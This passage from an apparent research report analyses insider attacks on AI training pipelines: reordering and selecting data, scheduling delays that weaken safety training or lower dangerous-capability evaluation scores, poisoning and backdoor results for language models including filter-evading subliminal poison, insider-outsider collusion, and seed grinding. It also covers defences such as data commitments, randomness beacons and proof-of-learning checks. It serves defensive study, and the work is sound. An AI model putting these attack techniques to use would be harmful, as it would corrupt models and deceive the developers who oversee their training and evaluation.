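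*Game of Threads* also gives convincing evidence for two parts of the attack separately, but doesn't demonstrate the whole attack on a protected run. Its published software includes an SGX program that demonstrates the pausing and monitoring but doesn't fully train a network. The accuracy results come from ordinary PyTorch code that loads a trained model and applies the harmful updates directly.

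Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest several defences, none of which stops all three attacks:

- Making workers wait for each other at the end of each epoch blocks the attacks that use an old learning rate.
- Keeping the learning rate on a central server has the same effect, although one SGX-based system, Chiron, left it with the workers to save computation.
- Discarding very stale updates helps against the attack with many workers, but only with a carefully chosen limit.
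- Methods that tolerate faulty workers assume that only a limited number misbehave, whereas an operating system can pause all of them.

### What synchronous training prevents

Synchronous training prevents stale updates because it waits for all the workers to finish before applying an update. It also keeps every worker on the same learning rate. Pausing one worker pauses the whole run, so an insider who could damage an asynchronous model by pausing workers can only delay a synchronous run.

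The customer-service company's fine-tuning run has 9,375 updates. If its loader engineer delays each batch by one second, a synchronous run takes about 2.6 hours longer and produces the same model. The model stays the same only if the software waits for each delayed batch and timing can't affect which data comes next, as it can with the PyTorch setting and the restarts described earlier. If the system instead starts extra work and keeps whatever finishes first, timing still determines what the model learns from.

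### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Developers usually pre-train large language models synchronously, but many now use asynchronous methods for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some responses take far longer to write than others, and synchronous training leaves expensive processors idle while the longest ones finish. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes using asynchronous generation for nearly all of the model's reinforcement learning. According to *Seer* (2025), however, many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it converges better and keeps rewards stable.

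A response is stale here if an older version of the model wrote it. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and varied only the lag, which is the number of updates between the version that wrote the responses and the version being trained. Training was stable with no lag, but with lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates, performance collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively and didn't recover.

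Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and how many updates passed before the software that writes the responses received a fresh copy of the model. The table shows how many updates each run lasted before collapsing. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave identical results.

| Updates between fresh copies | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.0000005 | Rate 0.0000002 | Rate 0.0000001 |
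|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the learning rate multiplied by the interval between fresh copies. At a learning rate of 0.0000002, a run with fresh copies every 8 updates was stable, but one with fresh copies every 16 updates collapsed. An insider who could only delay the copies could therefore cause a collapse in a run that was already near the boundary. Longer delays didn't make runs collapse sooner, although the measurements are coarse because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when a new copy started writing. Some of the runs that collapsed had improved at first, so early progress doesn't show that a run is safe.

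Nobody was attacking these runs, and both groups left out the usual corrections for staleness to study its effects. Corrections help but aren't always enough. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports a collapse at a lag of 10 updates despite a strong correction, while Xu and colleagues restored stability at high lags by damping updates that kept pushing in the same direction. A developer can easily notice a collapse and return to an earlier checkpoint, but telling sabotage from ordinary instability is harder.

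A scheduler can also change which responses enter training. Short responses finish first, so they dominate the early batches unless the developer intervenes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that this could teach the model a false link between length and reward. To prevent this, Solar Open 2's developers generate a large stock of responses before the first update, then draw each batch from across the full range of lengths. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a system that discards some early short responses and limits how many prompts from each dataset can be in progress at once. It notes that these limits help regulate each dataset's share of a batch, so whoever sets them has some control over the training mixture. An early version of the system, which sent out new prompts a whole batch at a time, caused severe oscillations in the training metrics. Although this was an engineering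 problem rather than an attack, it shows that the rule for sending out work can disturb training on its own.

An insider could also exploit limits on staleness. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model writes a response from that which builds up while the finished response waits for training. Hard problems tend to need longer responses, so a filter that rejects the stalest responses may reject hard problems disproportionately. Suppose a system discards anything more than 8 updates old, and that mathematical answers take 6 updates to write and chat replies take 1. If an insider delays every response by the same 3 updates, the mathematical answers arrive 9 updates old and are discarded, while the chat replies arrive 4 updates old and are kept. This is an inference from how the filters work, and there seems to be no published experiment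 with a malicious scheduler. A developer could detect the effect by counting discarded responses by topic.

Synchronous systems have a similar weakness if they drop slow responses. *RollPacker* (2025) points out that systematically leaving out prompts with long responses distorts the training sample. Its method moves those prompts into separate rounds, which changes their order but keeps them all.

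### Priorities in replay

Some reinforcement learning systems store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. With prioritised replay, the software draws the more informative items more often. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule, in which item $i$ has priority $p_i$ and the probability of drawing it is

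$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ all items are equally likely to be drawn, and higher values give priority more influence. With $\alpha = 1$ and three items with priorities 1, 1 and 8, the software draws the last one 80 per cent of the time. The standard correction for this bias gives frequently drawn items less weight in each update. At full strength, each draw of the last item would count one-eighth as much as a draw of either other item, so all three would have equal influence on average. Systems usually introduce this correction gradually, so some bias remains early in training, and the correction cannot compensate for items that the software never draws.

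Priorities can have a large effect. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, says that in the original work on Atari games, prioritised replay raised the median normalised score from 48 to 106 per cent and improved results in 41 of 49 games. Fatemi used the same idea to choose problems for a language model. If the model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the problem's priority is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the model succeeds half the time. In a small trial with 1,000 mathematics problems, this rule beat random selection at almost every measurement.

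The rule also gives a priority of zero to any problem the model always fails, so that problem would never come up again, even after the model had become able to solve it. Fatemi prevents this by retesting such problems from time to time. An insider could quietly remove a difficult topic by switching off the retests or lowering the topic's priorities directly, although no published experiment seems to have tried this. Either change would alter how often each problem appears, so the threat statement should list control of priorities under replacement as well as scheduling. Fatemi also found that training with standard settings was less stable on prioritised problems, because these produce larger updates.

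### Queues for human labelling

The order of a labelling queue can influence annotators' judgement. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a task in which people labelled tweets as hateful or offensive, and found that models trained on the resulting labels performed differently. A later analysis, reported in an abstract for Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), found that in all five versions, people were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive if it came later in its batch of 50. The researchers had assigned tweets to batches at random, so differences in content are unlikely to explain this. Neighbouring items may also matter. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts.

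An insider who managed such a queue could put posts about one group near the end of every batch, and a model might then learn to tolerate more abuse of that group. The insider wouldn't change any labels, and each annotator would still give an honest opinion. The effect of position has been observed, though the abstract doesn't give its size, and the attack is conjecture. Giving each annotator a separate random order would keep posts about any one group from always coming last.

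In active learning, a model chooses which items people label next, usually those it is least certain about. Attackers can target this selection rule. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, describes switching at random between several selection rules so that an attacker can't rely on any one. It also warns that the annotator may be an insider. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), the attacker also exploits the selection rule but alters data, so the results don't measure what control of the queue alone could do.

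### Job queues that delay evaluations or safety training

A cluster's job queue determines when whole programs run. There appear to be no published experiments on manipulating such a queue to harm a model, so any estimate of the harm has to be based on how developers use the results of delayed jobs.

An insider could distort an evaluation that has a time limit by slowing the machines it runs on, even if it starts on time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that other programs on a crowded machine could distort time-sensitive evaluations, and that its developers created a protected class of jobs to prevent this. It also reports that, on a set of programming tasks, teams of AI agents met the required standard in 13.6 per cent of attempts within one hour and 30.0 per cent within eight. If an insider slowed the machines so much that eight hours allowed only one hour's work, the measured score would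 fall by more than half. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low could lead a developer to release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Delays to safety training matter most when the release date is fixed. Suppose the training needs 40 hours, the release is 72 hours away, and an insider moves two 20-hour jobs ahead of it. Only 32 hours remain, so the run completes about 80 per cent of its planned updates. If the learning rate was due to fall towards the end, the run also stops before the updates with the lowest learning rates. If the company holds the release until the run finishes, the same change delays the model by eight hours but leaves its safety training intact.

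## Comparing these insiders with data poisoners and backdoor attackers

Data poisoners add or alter records, which the insiders described so far cannot do. Researchers have also tested poisoning on much larger models. A company that already defends against poisoning needs to know how well those defenses would also protect it from its loader engineer and data team.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

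*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* makes a strong case that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure the share, which made large models look fairly safe because even a tenth of a per cent of a modern training set is more text than most attackers could plant. The researchers in this study trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

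Fine-tuning gave similar results. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, switch to German after a trigger more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

They also tested how the arrangement of the poison affects a backdoor, which matters for an insider who controls the order of the data. They resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point, varying the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 per cent) and how often such a batch came up (every update, every second one or every fifth). The backdoor took hold after about the same number of poisoned samples regardless of how often poisoned batches came up, but it took more samples when each of those batches contained a larger share of poison. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number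 of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many samples on a single update.

The position of the poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning. They worked best when spread evenly through the run. Placed at the start, they mostly failed because training on the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. Placed at the end, they worked if there were at least 100 of them, but failed if the learning rate had fallen by then.

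A random shuffle already spreads poisoned examples evenly, so a poisoner gains little from an accomplice who can only change the order of the training data, at least in experiments like these.

More complicated behaviour seems to take more effort to plant. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, warns that poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine. But according to *Kerkoporta* (2026), planting a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent takes more than fine-tuning on a few poisoned records of an agent at work. How the records present the agent's reasoning affects whether the backdoor works in unfamiliar settings. The figure of 250 comes from making a model write gibberish, so a threat model shouldn't apply it to every behaviour.

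### Poison that looks harmless

The documents in those experiments are easy to recognise when someone reads them, but subliminal learning produces poison that is much harder to see. A teacher model is given an instruction such as "You love cats" and then generates unrelated text, usually lists of numbers. Software discards every list that contains anything other than numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes shows the same preference for cats.

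The effect occurs with ordinary prose as well as with numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a biased teacher paraphrased existing text and strict filters checked that the paraphrases were faithful. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) turns this into a poisoning attack that can survive data-level defences. The teacher writes concise answers while under a hidden instruction to favour some entity, such as the United Kingdom. The researchers then remove every answer that matches any of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" and "sterling". They also remove every answer in which a language model detects even the slightest favourable sentiment in any of three readings, which leaves what looks like a dataset for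 teaching brevity.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this channel is fragile. In the paper's tests, it worked only when the LoRA add-on was within a middle range of sizes, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but in only 12.9 per cent when the test used none. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

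The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is somewhat overstated. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports passing a preference for tigers to an 8-billion-parameter version of that model through paraphrased text. In a November 2026 study by Clarke and colleagues, a small Gemma model also picked up a habit of speaking German through full fine-tuning, although the habit faded in most runs. The owl preference that Feng and colleagues planted through data selection was similarly sensitive to training settings, so a defender can't assume that either channel works reliably, but can't dismiss either one.

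### The attackers side by side

In the table, "order" covers reordering and reshuffling, and "choice" covers replacement and subset selection.

| | Order | Choice | Scheduling | Poison with a trigger | Poison written by a biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | The sampler | The filters or the sampler | The operating system or the queue | Any way to get records into the pool, such as a public web page | A role in supplying model-written data |
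| **Knowledge needed** | Losses from the model or a surrogate; sometimes only labels | A small public model for subset selection; gradients from the model or a surrogate for replacement | Each worker's batch, for a targeted attack; nothing, for a delay | No access to the model's parameters | Usually the student's original model |
| **Traces in the dataset** | None | No altered records, but an unusual set of them, or unusual counts | None | Records that contain the trigger | Records that look ordinary one by one |
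| **Precision** | Mostly a general loss of accuracy | General habits in language models; a backdoor in image models | Collapse, or a lean towards one class | High | A preference or habit, which may appear only in matching contexts |
| **Persistence** | Visible 90 epochs after a one-epoch attack; later fine-tuning untested | Untested | Untested, though a long run can recover from a few late updates | Fades with clean training; mixed results for safety training | Unsettled |
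| **Largest model** | ResNet-50, about 25 million parameters | 8 billion parameters | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters | 13 billion parameters from scratch; GPT-3.5-turbo in fine-tuning | GPT-4.1, size undisclosed |

The last row is the main reason to rank these threats differently. Researchers have used poisoning to plant backdoors in models about 500 times larger than the largest model anyone has deliberately damaged through data order alone. Reinforcement learning runs with up to 3 billion parameters have collapsed, which is relevant to scheduling, but nobody was attacking those runs. Subset selection attacks have worked on language models of ordinary size, though only in fine-tuning, so a company that takes poisoned fine-tuning data seriously has about as much reason to take a hostile data team seriously.

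Access affects how likely an attack is. Anyone with a website can try to poison a model that trains on the web, while perhaps a dozen people can change its sampler. These insiders face fewer obstacles if they decide to act, but the company knows who they are.

Poisoning with a trigger is also the most precise of these attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a model with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model on eight standard tests. The backdoor sometimes responded to phrases that resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data largely stopped this. Testers are therefore less likely to set off a backdoor by accident if the poison arrives early and clean training follows, which is one way a poisoner could still benefit from an accomplice who controls timing.

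Persistence is harder to judge because the results conflict. Pretraining on clean data weakened the German backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. Training aimed at the behaviour weakened it much faster. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, and similar training cut it to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, which a real developer would not. They also cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training. In *Kerkoporta*, a short phase of reinforcement learning even helped the attacker, because it restored most or all of the model's lost performance on ordinary tasks and left the backdoor working.

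The equivalent test for a maliciously selected subset is still missing, but it would take fairly little compute. It would involve training on the selected preference pairs that made a model sycophantic, continuing with ordinary fine-tuning, and measuring sycophancy at intervals.

Some backdoor attackers edit a model's parameters directly instead of tampering with its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent's model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. This requires write access to the parameters, which none of the insiders in the table has, and it leaves anomalous edits that frontier AI agents can detect. An attack through data selection would leave no such edits, because ordinary training makes every change to the parameters.

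### An outsider plants and an insider selects

The table's columns describe attackers working alone. A poisoner and a selector can do more together, because the poisoner can add malicious data and the selector can make sure it is used for training.

Suppose a developer trains on a random 1 per cent sample of a pool of 10 million documents, or 100,000 documents, and an outsider has planted 250 poisoned documents in the pool. The sample should contain about 2.5 of them, and the chance that it contains ten or more is about 1 in 4,000. The attack almost certainly fails, because 100 documents were too few in the pretraining experiments and GPT-3.5-turbo needed at least 50 examples.

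If the person who draws the sample includes all 250 poisoned documents, the poison is 100 times more common in the training set than in the pool, and 250 documents were enough in both kinds of experiment. They still make up only one document in 400. Because they displace only about 248 ordinary documents out of 100,000, the average length, mix of topics and quality scores hardly change. Working alone, the outsider would have had to plant about 25,000 documents to expect 250 in the sample, which is more work and easier to notice.

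The selector also needs a way to recognise the right documents. A filter that searched for the trigger would be incriminating, but the poisoner can instead write documents to suit an existing rule. If the developer keeps the 1 per cent of documents with the highest quality scores, and all 250 poisoned documents score that well, they all get in without any change to the pipeline. The figure of 2.5 therefore applies only when the sample is random. The insider might then only need to tell the outsider how the scoring works, and an outsider who could guess the scoring rule wouldn't need an insider at all.

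Repetition could reduce the number further. In the *Olmo 3* illustration, the best pages appear seven times, so 36 documents would appear 252 times. The 2025 experiments varied the text of the poisoned documents, so it is an open question whether seven copies of one document have as much effect as seven different ones.

Each partner can deny half of the attack, because the outsider never touched the pipeline and the selector never wrote or altered a record. Threat models that treat attackers one at a time will tend to omit such pairs, and even the collusion survey by Duddu and colleagues covers only partnerships in which at least one attacker acts after training. The simplest remedy on paper is to add to the insider's threat statement that the insider "may know which records an outsider has planted."

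A scheduler would be less useful to a backdoor attacker. In the earlier example, a delayed job left safety training 80 per cent complete. If 100 suitable examples can suppress most of a backdoor, losing the last fifth of the training would probably not save it. The backdoor would be more likely to survive in the released model if safety training never ran, or ran only after the release.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

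The selector in that example brought the poison into the training set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that would let a selector help by choosing only clean records.

Clarke and colleagues told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of updates still produced no German, so the longer training wasn't the cause.

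Their explanation concerns ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a sequence always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to either. It tends to attach it to the task, which is the larger feature, and the habit then stays dormant in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only feature that can account for it. In a simplified regression model, the share of the habit that appears in conversation is

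$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ give the strength with which training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

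A selector controls both $n_c$ and $q$. Nobody acted as a selector in the experiments, but the experimenters' choices about the mixture closely resemble a data team's everyday decisions. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the German rate peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when none or all of them were. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect, while replacing half only weakened it.

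This probably conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. In the fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests behind that finding, every dataset contained as many refusals of harmful questions without the trigger as harmful answers to questions with it, so the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add was already there.

Adding clean data also strengthened the effect of poison that shows its content openly. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with one of 208 obsolete bird names, gave it a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1 per cent of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised this to 71.9 per cent. The increase was smaller for harmful behaviour. Training on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, each with a prompt that asked for this, produced misaligned answers 6.7 per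 cent of the time under that prompt, and 15.7 per cent when clean examples made up four-fifths of the data. However, the German habit needed about 500 poisoned lists regardless of the amount of clean data, and it weakened when batches held fewer than one poisoned example on average.

A defender who tests a supplier's data by itself can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. A company that trained a trial model on only Michael's 5,000 lists would see nothing wrong and approve them.

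### Which defences still work

Most defences against poisoning examine records, and they fail against an insider who only selects data because the records are genuine. The hashes match, the signatures and provenance are correct, and a content filter correctly passes each conversation. Certificates that guarantee a model's behaviour when an attacker alters up to a given number of samples don't help, because this insider alters none. Removing duplicates from the pool doesn't prevent a sampler from repeating records later.

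*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it may work against subliminal poisoning where content filters don't. These defences are weaker against an insider who selects a subset of honest human writing, because that subset has no biased author to test.

These defences still matter when a selector has a partner. If a filter removes the 250 planted documents from the pool, the selector can't choose them. As another safeguard, Clarke and colleagues propose standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from several suppliers. They haven't tested this, but when they deleted the names from their prompts, the German rate fell to zero in all nine settings they tried.

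Defences that examine the trained model carry over better, because a test of the model's answers doesn't depend on how the model acquired a behaviour. The exceptions are methods that look for a trigger. Microsoft has found that a poisoned language model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of a prompt, focuses on trigger tokens almost regardless of the rest of the text, which leaves a recognisable pattern. A subset chosen to make a model sycophantic in every conversation involves no trigger, so the model wouldn't show this pattern. Ordinary questions could still reveal the sycophancy if someone compared the answers with those of a model trained on a random subset.

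Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, and it might also weaken whatever a malicious selector has taught a model. But the data team usually chooses the clean data too, so a malicious member could include data that teaches the same thing.

Trial training also works against these insiders if it uses the complete data mixture and the settings of the real run. It can then reveal both the subset whose effect depends on how the developer trains and the poison that works only when mixed with clean data. Trial training takes more compute than scanning files, and for a large pretraining run it would be practical only on a much smaller model. The customer-service company's run is small enough to repeat at full size.

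## Fixing the order in advance and proving it was followed

A small company can repeat a whole run to find out what its data did to the model. It can also check the selection directly, by fixing the order of the data before training and then confirming that the run kept to it. The customer-service company could do this in five steps:

1. Freeze the dataset. A program hashes each of the 200,000 conversations, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. Its last hash, the root, commits the company to the dataset, because changing one comma in one conversation changes the root.
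2. Fix the sampling rule: three epochs, batches of 64, every conversation once per epoch, a fresh shuffle each time, and the exact shuffling algorithm.
3. Derive the seed from something no insider can choose.
4. Log the hash of every conversation in every batch, in the order in which the training program receives them.
5. Recompute the order from the list, the rule and the seed, and compare it with the log.

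The first two steps have to come before the third. A shuffle only rearranges positions, so a member of the data team who already knew the seed could work out which positions in the list would end up last and put the refund conversations there.

The training program should write the log, because malicious loader code could deliver one order and record another. A trusted execution environment could help verify that the program hasn't been altered. A log of 600,000 hashes of 32 bytes each takes up only about 19 megabytes. A pretraining run that cuts joined documents into windows would also have to record where each window starts.

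*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) describes a system built around such commitments. The system's manifest covers the data sources, filters, seed policy, shuffling and whether examples can repeat. Before training begins, an outside notary can record the dataset's root, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the manifest, so that nobody can change the plan later without being detected.

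The rule has to be exact, because even without tampering, two programs can turn the same seed into different orders if they read a number's bytes in different sequences. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses this problem in a protocol for drawing audit samples. The protocol's specification fixes every byte and includes worked test cases, and a second, independent implementation gave the same results.

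### Grinding for a bad seed

An insider who picks the seed can try many and keep the one whose order does the most harm. This is called seed grinding. Suppose accuracy follows a bell curve across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The table shows how far below average the worst seed should fall.

| Seeds tried | Standard deviations below average | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 points |
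| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 points |

The benefit of trying more seeds diminishes quickly, and even an insider who tried all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would gain only about 1.3 points. This estimate assumes a spread of 0.2, which the company should replace with the spread it measures for its own model.

Each trial also requires a training run, so an insider would probably test seeds on a smaller surrogate model. If the surrogate's scores correlate at 0.5 with the real model's, the expected loss from 1,000 seeds halves to about 0.32 points. The insider can do more damage with a narrow target. If the refund score has a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the worst of 1,000 seeds lowers it by about 3.2 points, and the average test score may hardly move.

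An insider can check where a seed's shuffle puts a particular conversation without training a model. Each conversation has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in the last tenth of the first epoch. By trying 1,000 seeds, an insider can expect to find one that puts three chosen conversations there. Trying all 4.3 billion seeds raises that number to nine, which is far too few to sort a dataset of 200,000.

### Where the seed should come from

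Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the seed from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, the $d_i$ are the training examples, the bars mean joining end to end, and $r$ is a 32-bit number the developer picks. The seed fixes both the starting parameters and the order. Choi and colleagues designed the scheme to stop a developer from inventing a second dataset that would explain the same model, and it seems well suited to that. It does little against grinding, because $r$, which lets developers run several experiments on one dataset, also gives an insider 4.3 billion seeds to choose from.

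Removing $r$ stops the loader engineer, who can't edit the conversations, but not the data team. Swapping two conversations in the list changes the seed without changing a word of the data, and a list of 200,000 has 20 billion possible swaps. Sorting the list by hash before computing the seed would prevent this, but an insider could still change the seed by adding or removing trailing spaces. Choosing whether each of 40 conversations ends in a space gives about a trillion versions of the dataset, all of which look the same to a reader.

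A commit-and-reveal scheme generates the seed independently of the dataset. Two or more people each choose a long secret number and publish its hash. Once all the hashes are public and the dataset is frozen, they reveal the numbers, and a program combines them into the seed. The result is unpredictable if at least one person chose at random and kept the number secret. The numbers must be long because anyone can reverse the hash of a 32-bit number by trying every possibility. The last person to reveal has a small advantage, since they can work out the seed first and then pretend to have lost their number. If the others agree to start again, that person can give the model the worse of two draws, an average loss of 0.11 points in the example above.

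A public randomness beacon removes the need for secret numbers. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, a network whose members jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value unless enough members collude, and each round has only one valid value. In their protocol, the data owner registers a commitment with several independent servers, and the beacon value two rounds after signing decides the sample. They built it to choose which records an auditor sees, but the same value could seed a shuffle. As a related safeguard, *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) lets the person checking the draw set the earliest point it may happen, so nobody can reuse randomness that is already public.

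A beacon alone doesn't prevent grinding. An insider could register 1,000 slightly different versions of the dataset before the same beacon round, wait a few seconds, and launch the version with the most useful seed. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that in their own setting, with 10 bad records in 1,000 and a 10 per cent sample, a single attempt at cheating escapes detection with a probability of 0.35, and at least one of five attempts does with a probability of 0.88. They propose that each server accept only one commitment under a name agreed in advance, and that the auditor query the servers about what they hold instead of trusting the owner's account.

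| Source of the seed | What could still go wrong if the insider can't edit the dataset | What an insider who can edit it slightly can still grind |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | The insider may control a free number in the formula | Any number of edits, in private, before the commitment |
| Commit-and-reveal | A participant may refuse to reveal and force a new draw | Versions committed before the reveal, if the rules allow several |
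| Public beacon | Someone may abandon a launch and ask for a new draw | Versions committed before the chosen round, if the rules allow several |

For a training run, the rule against abandoned draws can simply be that a restart after a crash keeps the old seed and continues the old order. If every crash brought a new seed, an insider who caused four crashes could keep the worst of five draws, about 0.23 points below average. The beacon is probably the best choice for the company because it costs almost nothing. The data team could send one message to someone outside the project, giving the root and the number of a beacon round that has not yet taken place.

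### Standards for the generator

A good seed does not protect the data order if someone has tampered with the generator that turns the seed into that order. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* tests how hard such tampering is to detect. The researchers altered one bit in every 64 in the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. They attacked randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input many times to certify how much an attacker could change it without changing the model's answer. With the altered generator, the method overstated this safe margin by up to 81 times.

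The strongest version was easy to detect with enough data. A subtler version, which overstated the margin by up to 18 times, began to fail NIST's standard tests of randomness only when each test received more than 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for the three most sensitive tests is 100 bits. The paper calls for standards specific to machine learning, with larger samples and tests of the distributions that models actually use. It also cites a precedent for the attack, a random number generator with a backdoor that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard.

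None of these experiments concerned data order, where the problem is easier. The paper explains that cryptographic generators are too slow for many machine-learning programs because they draw so many random numbers. The company's three shuffles need only about 600,000 draws, so a cryptographic generator would add almost no time. The check in step 5 also makes statistical tests less important, because if an auditor recomputes the order with separately written software, any tampering that changes the order shows up as a mismatch. Neither statistical tests nor recomputation exposes grinding, so a standard for data order should specify where seeds come from as well as which generators are acceptable.

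### Checking the model against the log

An outside auditor who doesn't trust the program that wrote the log needs evidence from the model. Choi and colleagues ask the developer for a training transcript, which contains the data and its order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters). Repeating the whole run would take far too much computation for a large model, so they looked for a test that needs less.

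A language model fits the examples it has just seen a little better than other examples, and this advantage fades. An auditor can therefore take a small sample from the segment of data that supposedly came just before a checkpoint and measure how far the loss on each example fell during that segment, relative to the loss on held-out text. If the claimed order is false, the fall for each example has about an even chance of exceeding the median fall for the training set. If 65 out of 100 exceed it, the order is probably true, because a false order would produce at least that many only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

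The test worked on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. When run on 1 per cent of the data, the new tests took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

The test only shows whether an example fell in the right segment, so a selection insider could sort all the conversations within each segment by topic and still pass. Retraining the segment from one checkpoint to the next would reveal the change. Choi and colleagues also warn that their methods miss small additions of data, including those that could plant a backdoor.

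### How people forged proofs of learning

Retraining between checkpoints comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to show who had trained a model. The owner saves checkpoints, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps between them and accepts each result that is close enough to the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging such a record would take as much work as training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported forging one with much less work in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

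Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't reproduce some of those forgeries and found that others worked only if the forger controlled the spacing of the checkpoints. They then found forgeries that took less computation and didn't require that control. One exploits the fixed tolerance, since a false record made of tiny updates can never be far wrong at any single step. Another exploits the verifier's shortcut of checking only the largest updates in each epoch. The forger computes those few honestly and makes up the rest.

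Both failures have fairly direct remedies. The tolerance should shrink when the update is small, and a version of this rule stopped all the attacks that Fang and colleagues tried. The auditor should choose segments at random after the developer has committed to the transcript, and a beacon is again useful for this.

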